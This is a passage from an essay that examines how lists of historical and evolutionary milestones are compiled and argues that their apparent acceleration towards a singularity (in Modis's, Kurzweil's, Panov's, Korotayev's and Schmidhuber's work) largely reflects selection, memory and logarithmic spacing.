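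Thomas Malthus was gloomier, arguing in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that unchecked population multiplies while the food supply grows only by steady additions. He thought that if labourers became better off, they would have more children, who would consume the gain. Over the next hundred years the population of Great Britain more than tripled, yet the average worker became considerably better off.

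David Ricardo wrote in 1817, when cotton mills and steam engines were common in northern England. He reasoned that a growing population would push farmers on to poorer land. Food would become more expensive and profits would fall until nobody had much reason to invest, though he thought this could be a long way off. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery, conceding that machines could harm workers by replacing them. He had thought hard about machines, but he did not foresee that output per person would keep rising for two centuries.

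These judgements were reasonable, because earlier periods of prosperity had faded and Smith was using the best precedents he had. Some people did notice the scale of the change. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate who compiled statistics, wrote in 1814 that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years was almost beyond belief. Contemporaries could see that cotton and iron were growing astonishingly fast, but not that the growth would last and spread to nearly everything else. Forecasters now put the Industrial Revolution on their lists because it did.

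The name also came late. A French diplomat wrote of an industrial revolution in France in 1799, and the economist Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to England in 1837. Friedrich Engels used it in German in 1845. It became a standard term in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on it at Oxford. His lectures appeared as a book in 1884, more than a century after 1760, his starting date for the period. Historians have argued about that date ever since, partly because measured national growth was slow at first.

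### Lost evidence and missing failures

Hindsight bias is a mistake about how foreseeable an event was. Studying only the events that turned out to matter is a different mistake, which social scientists call selecting on the outcome. A historian could avoid hindsight bias by faithfully reconstructing how uncertain things looked in 1776, and still select on the outcome by writing only about Britain. Fischhoff quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed" and pushing the defeated ones into the background.

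Of the 168 cables from 1979 that the historians selected, 17 had a high score for importance at the time, or about one in ten. Among the other cables, the figure was about one in 400. Someone who studied only the selected cables might conclude that urgent markings are a sign of a historic event. Cables with such markings were indeed more likely to be historic, but 753 others had equally high scores and did not turn out to be. Counting those requires the full archive, because the historians' selection leaves them out.

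Forecasters who use a list of past singularities see only the events that were selected. They may notice that farming and industry both began with a new source of energy, and that a similar technology is spreading now. But to judge what this implies, they also need to know how many new sources of energy led to nothing much. The current technology looks promising if two out of three such sources opened a new era, but not if only two out of 200 did. Forecasters can't work out which is true from a list that includes only the two successes.

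Some periods of growth have resembled the start of an industrial revolution without leading to one. In eleventh-century China, ironmasters greatly increased their output and fuelled some of their furnaces with coal, and merchants used paper money. The Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century had wind-powered sawmills, a stock exchange and some of the highest wages in Europe. An economist given only a description of the most advanced regions in 1750 might have struggled to say why Britain would be different.

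Older failures are harder to find because the evidence disappears. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij made a related argument about successes. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) questioned the common belief that many major evolutionary innovations happened only once. Vermeij compared 23 supposedly unique innovations, such as the genetic code and feathers, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, such as eyes and venom (Live Science, *Evolution Predictable Everywhere in the Universe, Scientist Says*). Most of the supposedly unique ones, apart from human language, were more than half a billion years old, and many of the repeated ones were much younger.

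Vermeij thought that old innovations look unique largely because the evidence of their repetitions has been lost. He looked at groups of animals that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, such as the shell tooth that some marine snails use to attack prey. Between 50 and 75 per cent of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives an example from photosynthesis. More than a billion years ago, the ancestors of plants and many algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known,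 compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them.

An innovation can also happen only once because the first success blocks later ones. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that this is why only two basic ways of living on light have evolved. Once organisms using those two methods had filled the available niches, a newcomer could not compete, however easily it might have evolved in an empty world. The Industrial Revolution may be another example. After Britain industrialised, other countries could buy its machines and hire its engineers, so none had the chance to industrialise independently. The fact that it happened only once is therefore weak evidence about how likely it was.

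UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* reports that Vermeij and Tracy Thomson counted 96 distinctive traits that molluscs have evolved. Forty-six appeared in the first 96 million years, and the other 50 over the next 444 million. Vermeij now says that events in the earliest stages of a history are unique and that repetition comes later, though in 2006 he thought it unlikely that early evolution worked so differently. If early breaks in human history were also unlike later ones, forecasters would have less reason to expect the next break to resemble farming.

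Missing records of successes and failures bias a forecast in opposite directions. If changes like farming happened several times and some left no trace, singularities are more common than a list suggests. If many promising starts led nowhere, any particular one is less likely to become a singularity. A forecaster who uses the time between past breaks only to predict when the next will come can reasonably ignore failed starts, because they never changed the long-run growth rate. But failed starts matter if the forecaster also says that a current technology looks like the beginning of the next break, because the chance of that break depends on how often such beginnings succeed.

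### Whether distance improves judgement

Historians can reasonably answer much of this by saying that hindsight shows what mattered, and that people at the time were often wrong. Toynbee knew more about the significance of Watt's engine than Smith did, even though Smith knew Watt. Later observers have seen the consequences and may also have better concepts. Astronomers have found images of black holes in old photographs whose original viewers did not recognise them, and economic historians can now estimate growth rates for centuries in which nobody collected the figures. On this view, calling farming a turning point is not suspect just because the judgement comes ten thousand years later.

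Hindsight does help in judging the size of an event. We can tell better today than people could in 1800 whether industry changed the world more than the stirrup did. But the further back we look, the less evidence remains of failures, such as villages that tried farming and gave it up. Older events are also known in less detail, which affects how they are spaced on a list.

The case for trusting hindsight is weakest for the most recent turning points on a list, because people have had the least time to see their effects. They have had ten thousand years to see what came of farming and about two and a half centuries for steam, but only a few decades for the World Wide Web. A forecaster who fits a curve that speeds up towards the present depends heavily on these recent entries.

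## How lists of milestones are made, and why they seem to speed up

Theodore Modis made the best-known attempt to measure the pace of history from its turning points. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he wanted to know how complexity had grown since the Big Bang. He conceded that nobody had a satisfactory definition of complexity or a practical way to measure it, so he worked from the dates of major events.

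### Thirteen lists and 28 milestones

Modis began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he collected 13 lists that other people had made. They included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, entries from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a biochemistry teacher's web page, and tables of fossils from books on human ancestors.

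Modis wanted the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe, but most of these compilers were answering other questions. Only two of the thirteen lists were direct answers to his. One came from Paul Boyer, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist, who gave no dates. Modis added the dates and left out Boyer's last two entries, in which human beings devastate the environment and then disappear, because they lay in the future.

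Modis wrote the other list himself after studying the first twelve, because they included so little about the twentieth century. Sagan, for example, put all of modern science and technology into a single final entry. Modis's list has three entries for the last hundred years: modern physics with the car and the aeroplane, then DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy, then the Internet with the human genome. The most recent part of the curve, which matters most to a forecast, therefore depends largely on one person's choices.

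Sagan's list shows how much a list's format can affect the spacing of its entries. He fitted the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. After Modis converted the calendar back into years, fourteen entries in a row, from the start of the Cambrian period to the first hominids, were about 41 million years apart. Ten more, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the Renaissance, were about 475 years apart. As Modis noticed, Sagan seems to have chosen these 24 of his 47 entries by filling in one day or second after another.

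The thirteen lists gave Modis 302 dates, many of them for the same events. To merge them, he sorted the dates into time intervals that lengthen logarithmically into the past, choosing the intervals so that each would contain one cluster of dates. He used the peaks of these clusters as his 28 "canonical" milestones.

Some grouping of this kind was necessary, since intervals short enough to separate the steam engine from the printing press would be far too short for the age of the dinosaurs. But this method also pushes the result towards even spacing on a logarithmic scale, because it merges events when the gap between them is small relative to their age, however many years it spans. Four of Sagan's entries fall between 4,800 and 3,400 years ago and are likely to end up in one or two clusters, while the transistor and the Internet stay separate although they are only 45 years apart.

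### Complexity as the inverse of a gap

Modis turned the dates into a measure of complexity with a definition. The importance of a milestone, he proposed, equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. It follows that

complexity added = importance / gap to the next milestone

He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, which makes complexity the inverse of the gap. The most recent milestone has no gap after it yet, so 28 milestones give only 27 values.

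Modis defended the assumption of equal importance by arguing that a list of only the very greatest events will contain events of roughly similar weight. That may be true of a list that one person makes by one standard. But in Modis's own list, the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record, comes 330 million years before the next entry, the first mammals. The entry for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy comes 45 years before the Internet. His formula therefore implies that the DNA entry added more than seven million times as much complexity as the Cambrian explosion. Modis did not measure the complexity of anything in either period. He derived his curve of rising complexity by inverting the gaps between milestones, so any bias in the gaps also biases the curve.

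Modis fitted two curves to the 27 values, plotting them against milestone number instead of date. The logistic curve, which he preferred, put the peak rate of change around 1990 and the next milestone around 2038. The exponential curve put the next milestone about 13 years away and all later ones within the 13 years after that. He warned that his error estimates did not account for the assumption of equal importance. For milestones of the last hundred years, where a cluster might consist of a single date, he had no spread from which to calculate an error, so he assigned the average error of the others.

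### Kurzweil's chart

The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, contains a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows years before the present and the vertical axis shows the time to the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

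Kurzweil's sources for the chart, listed in *Countdown to Singularity*, are mostly scientific papers on fossils and early humans. For later entries he used a pictorial history of wheels, an encyclopaedia of science and a computer museum's timeline. These sources can be used to date events, but not to decide whether the personal computer belongs on the same chart as the origin of life.

He anticipated this objection. He wrote that he had chosen the events on the first chart himself, but that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". To show this, he plotted fifteen lists together and got a thicker line with the same slope.

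In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) pointed out that all the data came from two articles Modis himself had written. As he had said at the time, two of the lists were not independent of the rest, because he had supplied the dates for one and written the other. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others. Modis also complained that Kurzweil had neither checked the quality of the data nor estimated the uncertainties.

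A logarithmic chart also makes imprecise data look orderly. On an axis that covers ten powers of ten, doubling an event's age moves the point by only 3 per cent of the axis's length. Even fifteen independent, carefully dated lists could produce the same line only because their compilers shared a habit of spacing events in a particular way.

### How even spacing produces a singularity

Suppose that a list is evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each event is 1/r as old as the one before. If one event has age a, the next has age a/r, and the gap between them is

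a − a/r = a(1 − 1/r)

The rate of events is one divided by the gap:

rate = [r/(r − 1)] / a

If each event is half as old as the one before, then r = 2, the gap after an event of age a is a/2, and the rate is 2/a. This rate follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity as a approaches zero, which is the year the compiler is writing. The table shows such a list as compilers in 1900 and 2000 would each see it.

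| Age of event in years | Gap to next event in years | Events per century at that rate | Date for a compiler in 1900 | Date for a compiler in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 800 | 0.125 | 300 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.25 | 1100 | 1200 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 1500 | 1600 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 1700 | 1800 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 1800 | 1900 |
| 50 | 25 | 4 | 1850 | 1950 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 8 | 1875 | 1975 |

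The compiler of 1900 finds that turning points were arriving at a rate of eight per century in 1875. The compiler of 2000 finds a rate of only 1.6 per century for the same year, because 1875 is now 125 years ago instead of 25. Both compilers see history accelerating towards a singularity in their own time, and they would see this whatever kind of event they listed. The formula has the same form as Korotayev's for the pace of history, with the compiler's own year in place of 2029.

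Because the gap is a fixed fraction of the age, such a list also gives a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The value of r has little effect on the line. If each event is half as old as the one before, the gap is half the age, and if each is a tenth as old, the gap is nine-tenths of the age. The two lines are parallel, and the gaps on one are 1.8 times as long as those on the other, on a chart where gaps differ by factors of millions.

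A short list that covers both cosmic history and recent technology has to speed up enormously, whether or not its compiler intends it. Modis's list has 25 entries, from the Big Bang, dated 15 billion years ago, to the Internet, dated five years ago. To cover that range in 24 steps, the age of each event has to be, on average, the previous event's age divided by about 2.5. The same average holds for any list with that length and those endpoints, whatever events lie between them. If Modis had spaced his entries evenly in ordinary time, they would have been about 625 million years apart, with none between the first animals and the Internet.

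The compiler can still decide how regular the steps are. Only Modis himself and Boyer answered Modis's question directly, and only Modis's list is close to evenly spaced, with two, three or four entries for every factor of ten between 10 billion years ago and 100 years ago. Boyer's list has 13 of its 23 past milestones between five billion and two billion years ago, as one might expect from a biochemist, and none between one million and 5,000 years ago.

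### The argument over the chart, 2000 to 2006

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted to find. To show how easy this is, Lanier described a curve of moral progress that runs through American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. The curve reaches a singularity around 1969, when Lanier was nine. He remembered the giddiness of the time, and how depressed people were when the singularity failed to arrive. He thought such trends were real, but that each ran into limits or other trends.

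Kevin Drum, a political blogger, agreed with most of Kurzweil's book but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to August 2005 and found that inventions on the scale of the computer should by then have been arriving about once a week. The formula for r = 2 gives a similar result. After an event in 1975, it predicts the next in 1990, which fits the World Wide Web well. But it also predicts seven more by the end of July 2005, five of them in the preceding two years.

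Kurzweil replied by email that extending such a plot wasn't valid. He said it was meant to show that change had accelerated in the past, and that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot run into the future. He said forecasts should use an ordinary time axis, like the one in his chart of how quickly people adopted technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone.

Kurzweil was right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only from 1975 to 2005, years that had already passed. If the line describes past acceleration, it should describe those years too. Kurzweil could fairly have said instead that nobody can yet recognise last month's turning points, but that casts doubt on the most recent events he did plot. His reply is also hard to reconcile with the chart's title, since a chart cannot count down to anything if nobody may extend it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot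 Happen* (2012), Modis made the same objection more forcefully, pointing out that the exponential pattern requires more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century.

The writer Kevin Kelly extended Drum's point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity arriving that year, and that charts drawn at the time of the first cities or the invention of radio would also have shown one arriving then. An ordinary time axis has the same problem, because the steep part of an exponential curve moves whenever somebody redraws the graph later. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom, always near and therefore meaningless.

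The chart would look the same at any date, so it gives no information about whether a singularity is near, but it doesn't follow that there can't be one. When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition, such as water freezing, reorganises the parts of a system and can happen abruptly while the temperature changes smoothly. A reply that appears to be Kelly's agreed and added that such a transition could come "any day now". Smooth curves through past milestones don't help predict such a transition.

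Tech Liberation's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) made the argument with an imaginary chart from 1906. The chart would have shown the printing press at 450 years ago, the steam engine at 200, the railway at 100, the telegraph at 70, the telephone at 30 and radio at 12. On average, each is slightly less than half as old as the one before, so the list closely fits the r = 2 pattern. The blogger joked that humans would evidently transcend biology around 1945. He or she also asked why Kurzweil counted the telephone, electricity and radio as a single event, when each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. Counted as three events about 15 years apart, they would not have fit the line.

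The imaginary chart is limited as evidence because a blogger in 2006 picked its entries to make a point. A list that someone actually compiled in 1906 would be a much better test.

### More people, more milestones

Two other blog posts from January 2006 each proposed a different cause for the pattern in Modis's data. The earlier one, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), compared the rate of Modis's milestones over the last two thousand years with the size of the world's population. On a logarithmic chart the two lines had about the same slope, and the ratio between them was roughly the one in the title. More people have more ideas, so this explanation does not require complexity that feeds on itself.

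By this rule, the world's one billion people around 1800 would produce two milestones a century, and the six billion of 2000 would produce twelve. The rule fits Modis's own list only loosely, predicting about four milestones for the second half of the twentieth century where the list has two. It also implies that a person alive in 2000 was no more likely to cause a turning point than someone living under the emperor Augustus, despite universities, laboratories and libraries. Population also can't explain why the milestones before humans existed speed up.

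For those, the same blogger proposed the "special present" fallacy eleven days later. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) derives the straight line from even spacing on a logarithmic scale, much as above, and explains why a compiler would choose that spacing. People want a list to cover a very long period and also to reach their own time, but the more distant an event is, the less it interests them. Somebody in 1600 might have listed as many great events for the previous century as we would for the twentieth, but a modern compiler reduces that earlier century to the Reformation.

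To test this, the blogger checked whether the gaps in Modis's data were proportional to the ages of the events. A straight line accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation (an R-squared of 0.7). This is weaker support than it sounds, because on a linear scale the gaps of billions of years are so much larger than the others that the figure depends almost entirely on the few oldest milestones. It would barely change if the last ten thousand years followed some other pattern.

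The post left open how much of the acceleration came from population and how much from selection, but tentatively suggested that population was the main cause in historical times. The answer matters a great deal for forecasting, because acceleration caused by population growth is real and should fade as that growth slows, whereas acceleration caused by selection may not be there at all. Comparing lists compiled at different dates could in principle show which explanation is right. Under the population account, compilers in 1900 and 2000 should find about the same number of turning points in the 1870s, while under the special-present account the later compiler should find far fewer.

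### Schmidhuber's halving list

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued both for and against a converging history. He started with computing, where the intervals between major breakthroughs roughly halved. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's idea of a programmable computer came about two centuries later, the theory and first working machines about one century after that, and the World Wide Web half a century later, in 1990. If the pattern holds, the next breakthrough was due in 2015 and the series converges in 2040.

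In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber then applied the same end date to all of human history. He measured time in 80-year lifetimes and found a major chapter of the history books each time the interval before the end date halved. The table gives his entries in shortened form, with the dates his formula implies.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Implied date | Schmidhuber's events |
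|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Farming and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | First high civilisations, writing |
| 32 | 500 BCE | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
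| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent. For the entry at 1400, that means about 64 years either way, yet the entry also includes the Reformation, which began in 1517. With several centuries of events to choose from, it would be easy to find a suitable one near each date. The early entries also provide almost no support for 2040 as the end date. Moving the end date by 40 years changes the time between it and 1400 by 6 per cent, and the time between it and the start of farming by less than half a per cent, so only the last few entries can distinguish 2040 from 2000 or 2080.

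Other people have chosen other end dates. Richard Coren, whose list of critical transitions Modis used to check his own, counted back to his last two events from 2140. That makes printing 695 years old and the electronic computer 195, between a quarter and a third as old. Counted from 2000, the computer would be only a tenth as old as printing, and the last step would look much less like the earlier ones.

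Schmidhuber told readers to take his own list "with a grain of salt". He explained that he was born in 1963 and could not expect to live long past 2040, so his wish to see the convergence might have led him to notice patterns that suited it and overlook others. He suspected the same bias in Kurzweil's sources, because their compilers were all contemporaries.

He then imagined a historian in 1525. Western printing had begun around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. The historian would expect the next intervals to be 12, 6 and 3 years, with history converging around 1540. The three events looked enormous in 1525 and still do, but the historian would be wrong to infer anything about the 1530s from the shrinking intervals between them.

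Schmidhuber published an updated version six years later. In a commentary printed with it (Schmidhuber 2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote that he had picked his advances "tendentiously" to match the kind of AI he worked on. He favoured neural networks, which learn from examples. They thought the greatest achievement of the new millennium was Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which used a different approach. Experts in 2012 therefore disagreed about the most important event of the previous decade in their own field. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems, and few people compiling a list today would include Watson.

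### What people remember

Schmidhuber suspected that the pattern might come from memory. Perhaps individuals and societies give equal memory to successive stretches of the past, each twice as long as the one after it. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago would then get about as much space in history books as the period from two to four. If one great event survives from each stretch, the gaps between events shrink by about half each time. He thought this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who believe the end is near.

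The rule predicts that the attention people give to an average year halves each time its age doubles. Research on collective memory supports the general idea better than the exact rule. In 2014, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Andrew DeSoto reported on American students who had been asked in 1974, 1991 or 2009 to name all the presidents. In each group, recall declined in a roughly straight line going back through the eight or nine presidents before the one in office. Among earlier presidents, students did well mainly on the founders and Lincoln. Roediger and DeSoto predicted that by about 2040 Truman would be as obscure as McKinley is now.

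This supports the special-present argument in one important respect, because the stretch people remembered well moved forward with the date of the test. But Schmidhuber's rule doesn't predict a straight-line decline, and people remember George Washington better than his distance in time would suggest. People seem to remember beginnings well, which may be one reason so many lists of milestones start with the first of something.

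In 2019, Cristian Candia and colleagues studied how attention to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies declines over time. Attention dropped quickly while people were still talking about a work, then far more slowly once the work was remembered mainly through records. The quick phase lasted about six years for music and 20 to 30 for biographies. They described the decline as the sum of two exponentials. In the long run, such a curve falls faster than under Schmidhuber's rule, although the two can look alike over a few decades.

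Anna Samoilenko and colleagues found in 2017 that Wikipedia articles on the histories of the world's countries, across 30 languages, lean heavily towards recent events. That fits the conjecture, but it would also be expected if more has happened recently. The studies of presidents and songs partly avoid this problem because they track how attention to the same kind of thing changes as it ages. But they cover a couple of centuries at most, and forgetting a song is very different from leaving a millennium out of a textbook.

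### Why history may have sped up all the same

A pattern that compilers would produce in any case can't show whether history has accelerated. Tech Liberation conceded in 2006 that such a pattern doesn't rule out acceleration, and agreed that technology had obviously advanced faster in recent times than thousands of years ago.

The list doesn't show whether invention accelerated. Suppose people made exactly one great invention every century for the last 1,600 years, and a compiler keeps only the best from each doubling of age. The compiler has eight inventions to choose from between 1,600 and 800 years ago, four between 800 and 400, two between 400 and 200, and one between 200 and 100. The milestones on the resulting list get closer together towards the present, even though the rate of invention was constant. The list would have the same spacing if invention had really accelerated, so that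 each of those periods produced the same number of great inventions.

The two cases differ in how important the entries are. In the steady world, the oldest entry was chosen over seven other events and the most recent over none, so older entries will tend to be more important. Modis excluded this possibility by assuming that all milestones are equally important. If importance instead rises in proportion to the gap between milestones, his formula gives every milestone the same complexity, and the growth disappears. Many people would say that farming has mattered more than the Internet has so far, and they may well be right, but nobody has a scale for checking this.

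Better evidence of acceleration comes from quantities that don't depend on anyone's choice of events, such as Hanson's estimates of how fast world output doubles. The ancient figures are rough, but forgetting minor Bronze Age inventions would not produce a sixtyfold difference in doubling times. Stone tools also suggest acceleration. Early humans made hand-axes of much the same basic form for more than a million years, and archaeologists have found great numbers of them, so there is plenty of evidence that change was very slow in that period.

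Such measurements don't reproduce Kurzweil's line. Hanson's figures show long periods of fairly steady growth with abrupt changes between them, and stone tools can't be used to measure the pace of the last century. A forecaster can use these measurements to argue that history has accelerated, but not to justify a smooth curve from the origin of life to the present or any date predicted by extending it.

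## Whether agreement between lists answers the charge of subjectivity

Forecasters who use milestone lists have a good reply to the charge of subjectivity, which is that separately compiled lists agree. If two people work independently from different sources and arrive at the same curve, personal taste is a poor explanation for it. Korotayev (2018) made this argument in the most detail in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He admitted serious doubts about how the compilers had chosen, described and dated their milestones, and said he took their results seriously only after comparing two lists himself.

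### Two lists and one curve

One of the lists was Modis's, in the version Kurzweil used, which leaves out the Big Bang and has 27 entries. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, compiled the other in Moscow at about the same time, and he and Modis didn't know of each other's work. Panov looked for "biospheric revolutions", which he also called phase transitions. In most of his entries, one leading form of life or society gives way to another, as when mammals took over after the dinosaurs died out. The table shows ten of his twenty entries beside the closest ones on Modis's list.

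| Panov's event | Panov's date | Closest entry on Modis's list | Modis's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | Origin of life and of the Earth | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago | Cambrian explosion | 430 million years ago |
| Reptiles take over the land | 235 million years ago | First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million years ago |
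| Mammals take over | 66 million years ago | First primates, asteroid collision | 54.6 million years ago |
| Fire | 700,000–600,000 years ago | Fire | 325,000 years ago |
| Farming | 12,000–9,000 years ago | Farming | 11,000 years ago |
| Printing and early manufacturing | 1450–1550 | Renaissance, printing, New World | about 1461 |
| Steam and electricity | 1830–1840 | Steam engine, political revolutions | about 1775 |
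| Information revolution | 1950 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | about 1950 |
| Collapse of the Communist bloc, global information | 1991 | Internet, human genome | about 1995 |

Korotayev found only one event, the origin of life, with more or less the same name and date on both Modis's and Panov's lists. At least seven of Modis's entries have no counterpart on Panov's list. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven, and few of them match well.

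For each event, Korotayev divided one by the number of years to the next event, which gives the pace of history in events per year. He then searched for the end date and the curve that came closest to all these rates. With x as the number of years left before the end date, he obtained:

- Modis's list: rate = 2.054 / x^1.003, ending in 2029
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / x^1.01, ending in 2027

Because both exponents are close to 1, Korotayev treated the curves as simple hyperbolas, and the one for Modis's list becomes 2.054/(2029 − t). The fit looks very good, since the curves account for about 99.9 per cent of the variation (R² is 0.9989 for Modis's list and 0.9991 for Panov's). Korotayev had expected the two equations to be fairly similar, but they were more similar than he expected, and neither Modis nor Panov had tried to fit a curve of this kind.

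He expects a slowdown partly because of what happened to world population. It also followed a hyperbola, with a singularity in 2026, but it departed from that curve in the early 1970s and its growth has been slowing ever since. He thinks the pace of history has already begun to slow in the same way. So even if the two lists reflect a real pattern, on his reading it doesn't support Kurzweil's forecast.

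### What the constant near 2 measures

If the time remaining to the end date shrinks by the same factor r from each event to the next, the constant is r/(r − 1), whatever the events are. It is exactly 2 when each event is half as far from the end date as the one before (r = 2). This is arithmetic, not a finding of Korotayev's, but it offers another explanation of his result, which is that Modis and Panov may have shared a habit in how they spaced events.

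The constant also changes slowly with r. It is 3 for r = 1.5, 1.5 for r = 3, and 1.1 for r = 10, so two compilers could space their events quite differently and get similar constants.

The average value of r depends on how many entries a compiler uses to cover a given period. Panov covers the time from four billion years ago to 1950 in 18 steps, so each event is on average 1/2.7 as old as the one before. Modis takes 26 steps to get from ten billion years ago to 1995, and his average is 1/2.1. If the ratio were the same at every step, the constants would be 1.6 for Panov and 1.9 for Modis. Korotayev's figures are closer together than these, partly because he rounded the exponents after fitting the curves. With the exponent fixed at 1 from the start, the constant is about 1.7 for Panov and nearly 2.0 for Modis.

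Korotayev gives the constant a historical meaning. His formula yields one shift per century for 1829, and he cites the Industrial Revolution as an example. But a compiler who covered Modis's range with 50 evenly spaced entries would get a constant of about 3, and a shift every 67 years at the same date. Korotayev also assigns each rate to the start of the gap he calculated it from. He notes that his colleague Alexey Fomin used the middle of the gap instead and got a constant closer to 1.

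### Why a near-perfect fit is weak evidence

An R² of 0.999 is less remarkable here than it would be for annual crop yields, because the gaps between events range from billions of years to a few decades. Almost any curve that gets the powers of ten right will account for nearly all of the variation. For example, Panov puts 250,000 years between fire and the first symmetrical stone tools, while the fitted curve gives about 390,000, yet this error of 140,000 years hardly affects R².

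Part of the fit also comes from the method. Korotayev calculated both the pace and the time left from the same list of dates. If an event happened 500 years before the end date, the next event on the list must come within those 500 years, so gaps have to shrink as the end approaches. By a rough calculation, twenty dates scattered at random along a logarithmic timeline as long as Panov's would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

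The two lists do better than that, so their spacing is unusually even. But a compiler who wanted to leave no period empty would also produce even spacing, and Modis's way of merging dates made that more likely.

R² is least useful for determining the date, which is what forecasters most want from it. With the exponent held at 1, moving the end date for Modis's list from 2029 to 2045 leaves R² at 0.999 to three decimal places. Moving it to 2100 lowers R² only to 0.998. Panov used a different method on his own list and calculated a singularity in 2004, 23 years before the date Korotayev got from the same list.

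Other lists give later dates. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, divided the last 40,000 years into four systems of production, each with six phases, and counted every change of phase as an event. The same type of equation fitted their list with an R² of 0.99, but put the singularity in the early twenty-second century. Their theory holds that the relative lengths of the phases stay about the same from one system to the next, so the list already had some of this regularity before they fitted the equation.

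Korotayev and David LePoire later edited a book on the subject, whose contributors disagreed about both the date and the type of curve. *Fresh Look at the Global History* (Harper, 2020), a review of the book, reports that Sergey Dobrolyubov accepted the hyperbolic pattern but questioned what happens near its end, and put the singularity in 3930. Graeme Snooks argued that the long-run trend is exponential, in which case there is no singularity date.

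### What it would take for lists to be independent

None of Panov's 30 sources was among Modis's sources. Eighteen were Russian works, nine were Western works in Russian translation and three were in English. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's paper because the later English version added articles from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which Modis had also consulted.

But different books can repeat the same conventions. Five consecutive entries in Panov's list mark the beginnings of standard geological divisions, from the Palaeozoic to the Quaternary, which geologists in different countries share. Geologists divide recent time more finely, partly because younger rocks are more likely to have survived, so the entries in a list that follows these divisions will get closer together for that reason too. Both compilers also follow a European outline of history that includes the fall of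 Rome and the Renaissance. A historian of China might not choose either event.

The most important thing the compilers share is the date at which they were writing. A compiler in Moscow and one in Geneva who both space their events evenly back from about 2000 will get similar end dates even if their lists have no event in common. In 2003 Panov, working in Moscow, ended his list with the collapse of the Communist bloc, which he ranked with the Cambrian explosion. Modis chose the Internet. Although they chose different events, both placed one of that rank in the 1990s, which is all that fitting the curve requires.

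Korotayev takes the small overlap between Modis's and Panov's lists as evidence that the pattern is real, since neither can have copied the other. He could be right, because random samples can share few items and still show the same pattern. But Modis and Panov chose their events, and if both had detected the great jumps in evolution, one would expect them to name mostly the same ones.

A further argument comes from population growth. Fomin calculated that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, about the same factor by which the gaps between revolutions shrank. This fits the theory that more people produce more inventions, which allow more people to live. But the match is to be expected if population follows a hyperbola that ends in 2027. Population is then inversely proportional to the time left, so any list in which each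 event is 1/2.7 as far from 2027 as the one before will show population growing 2.7 times between events. Population growth is good evidence that something in history accelerated, but it doesn't show that Panov picked the right events, and it can't explain the entries from before there were people.

### Checks on a list

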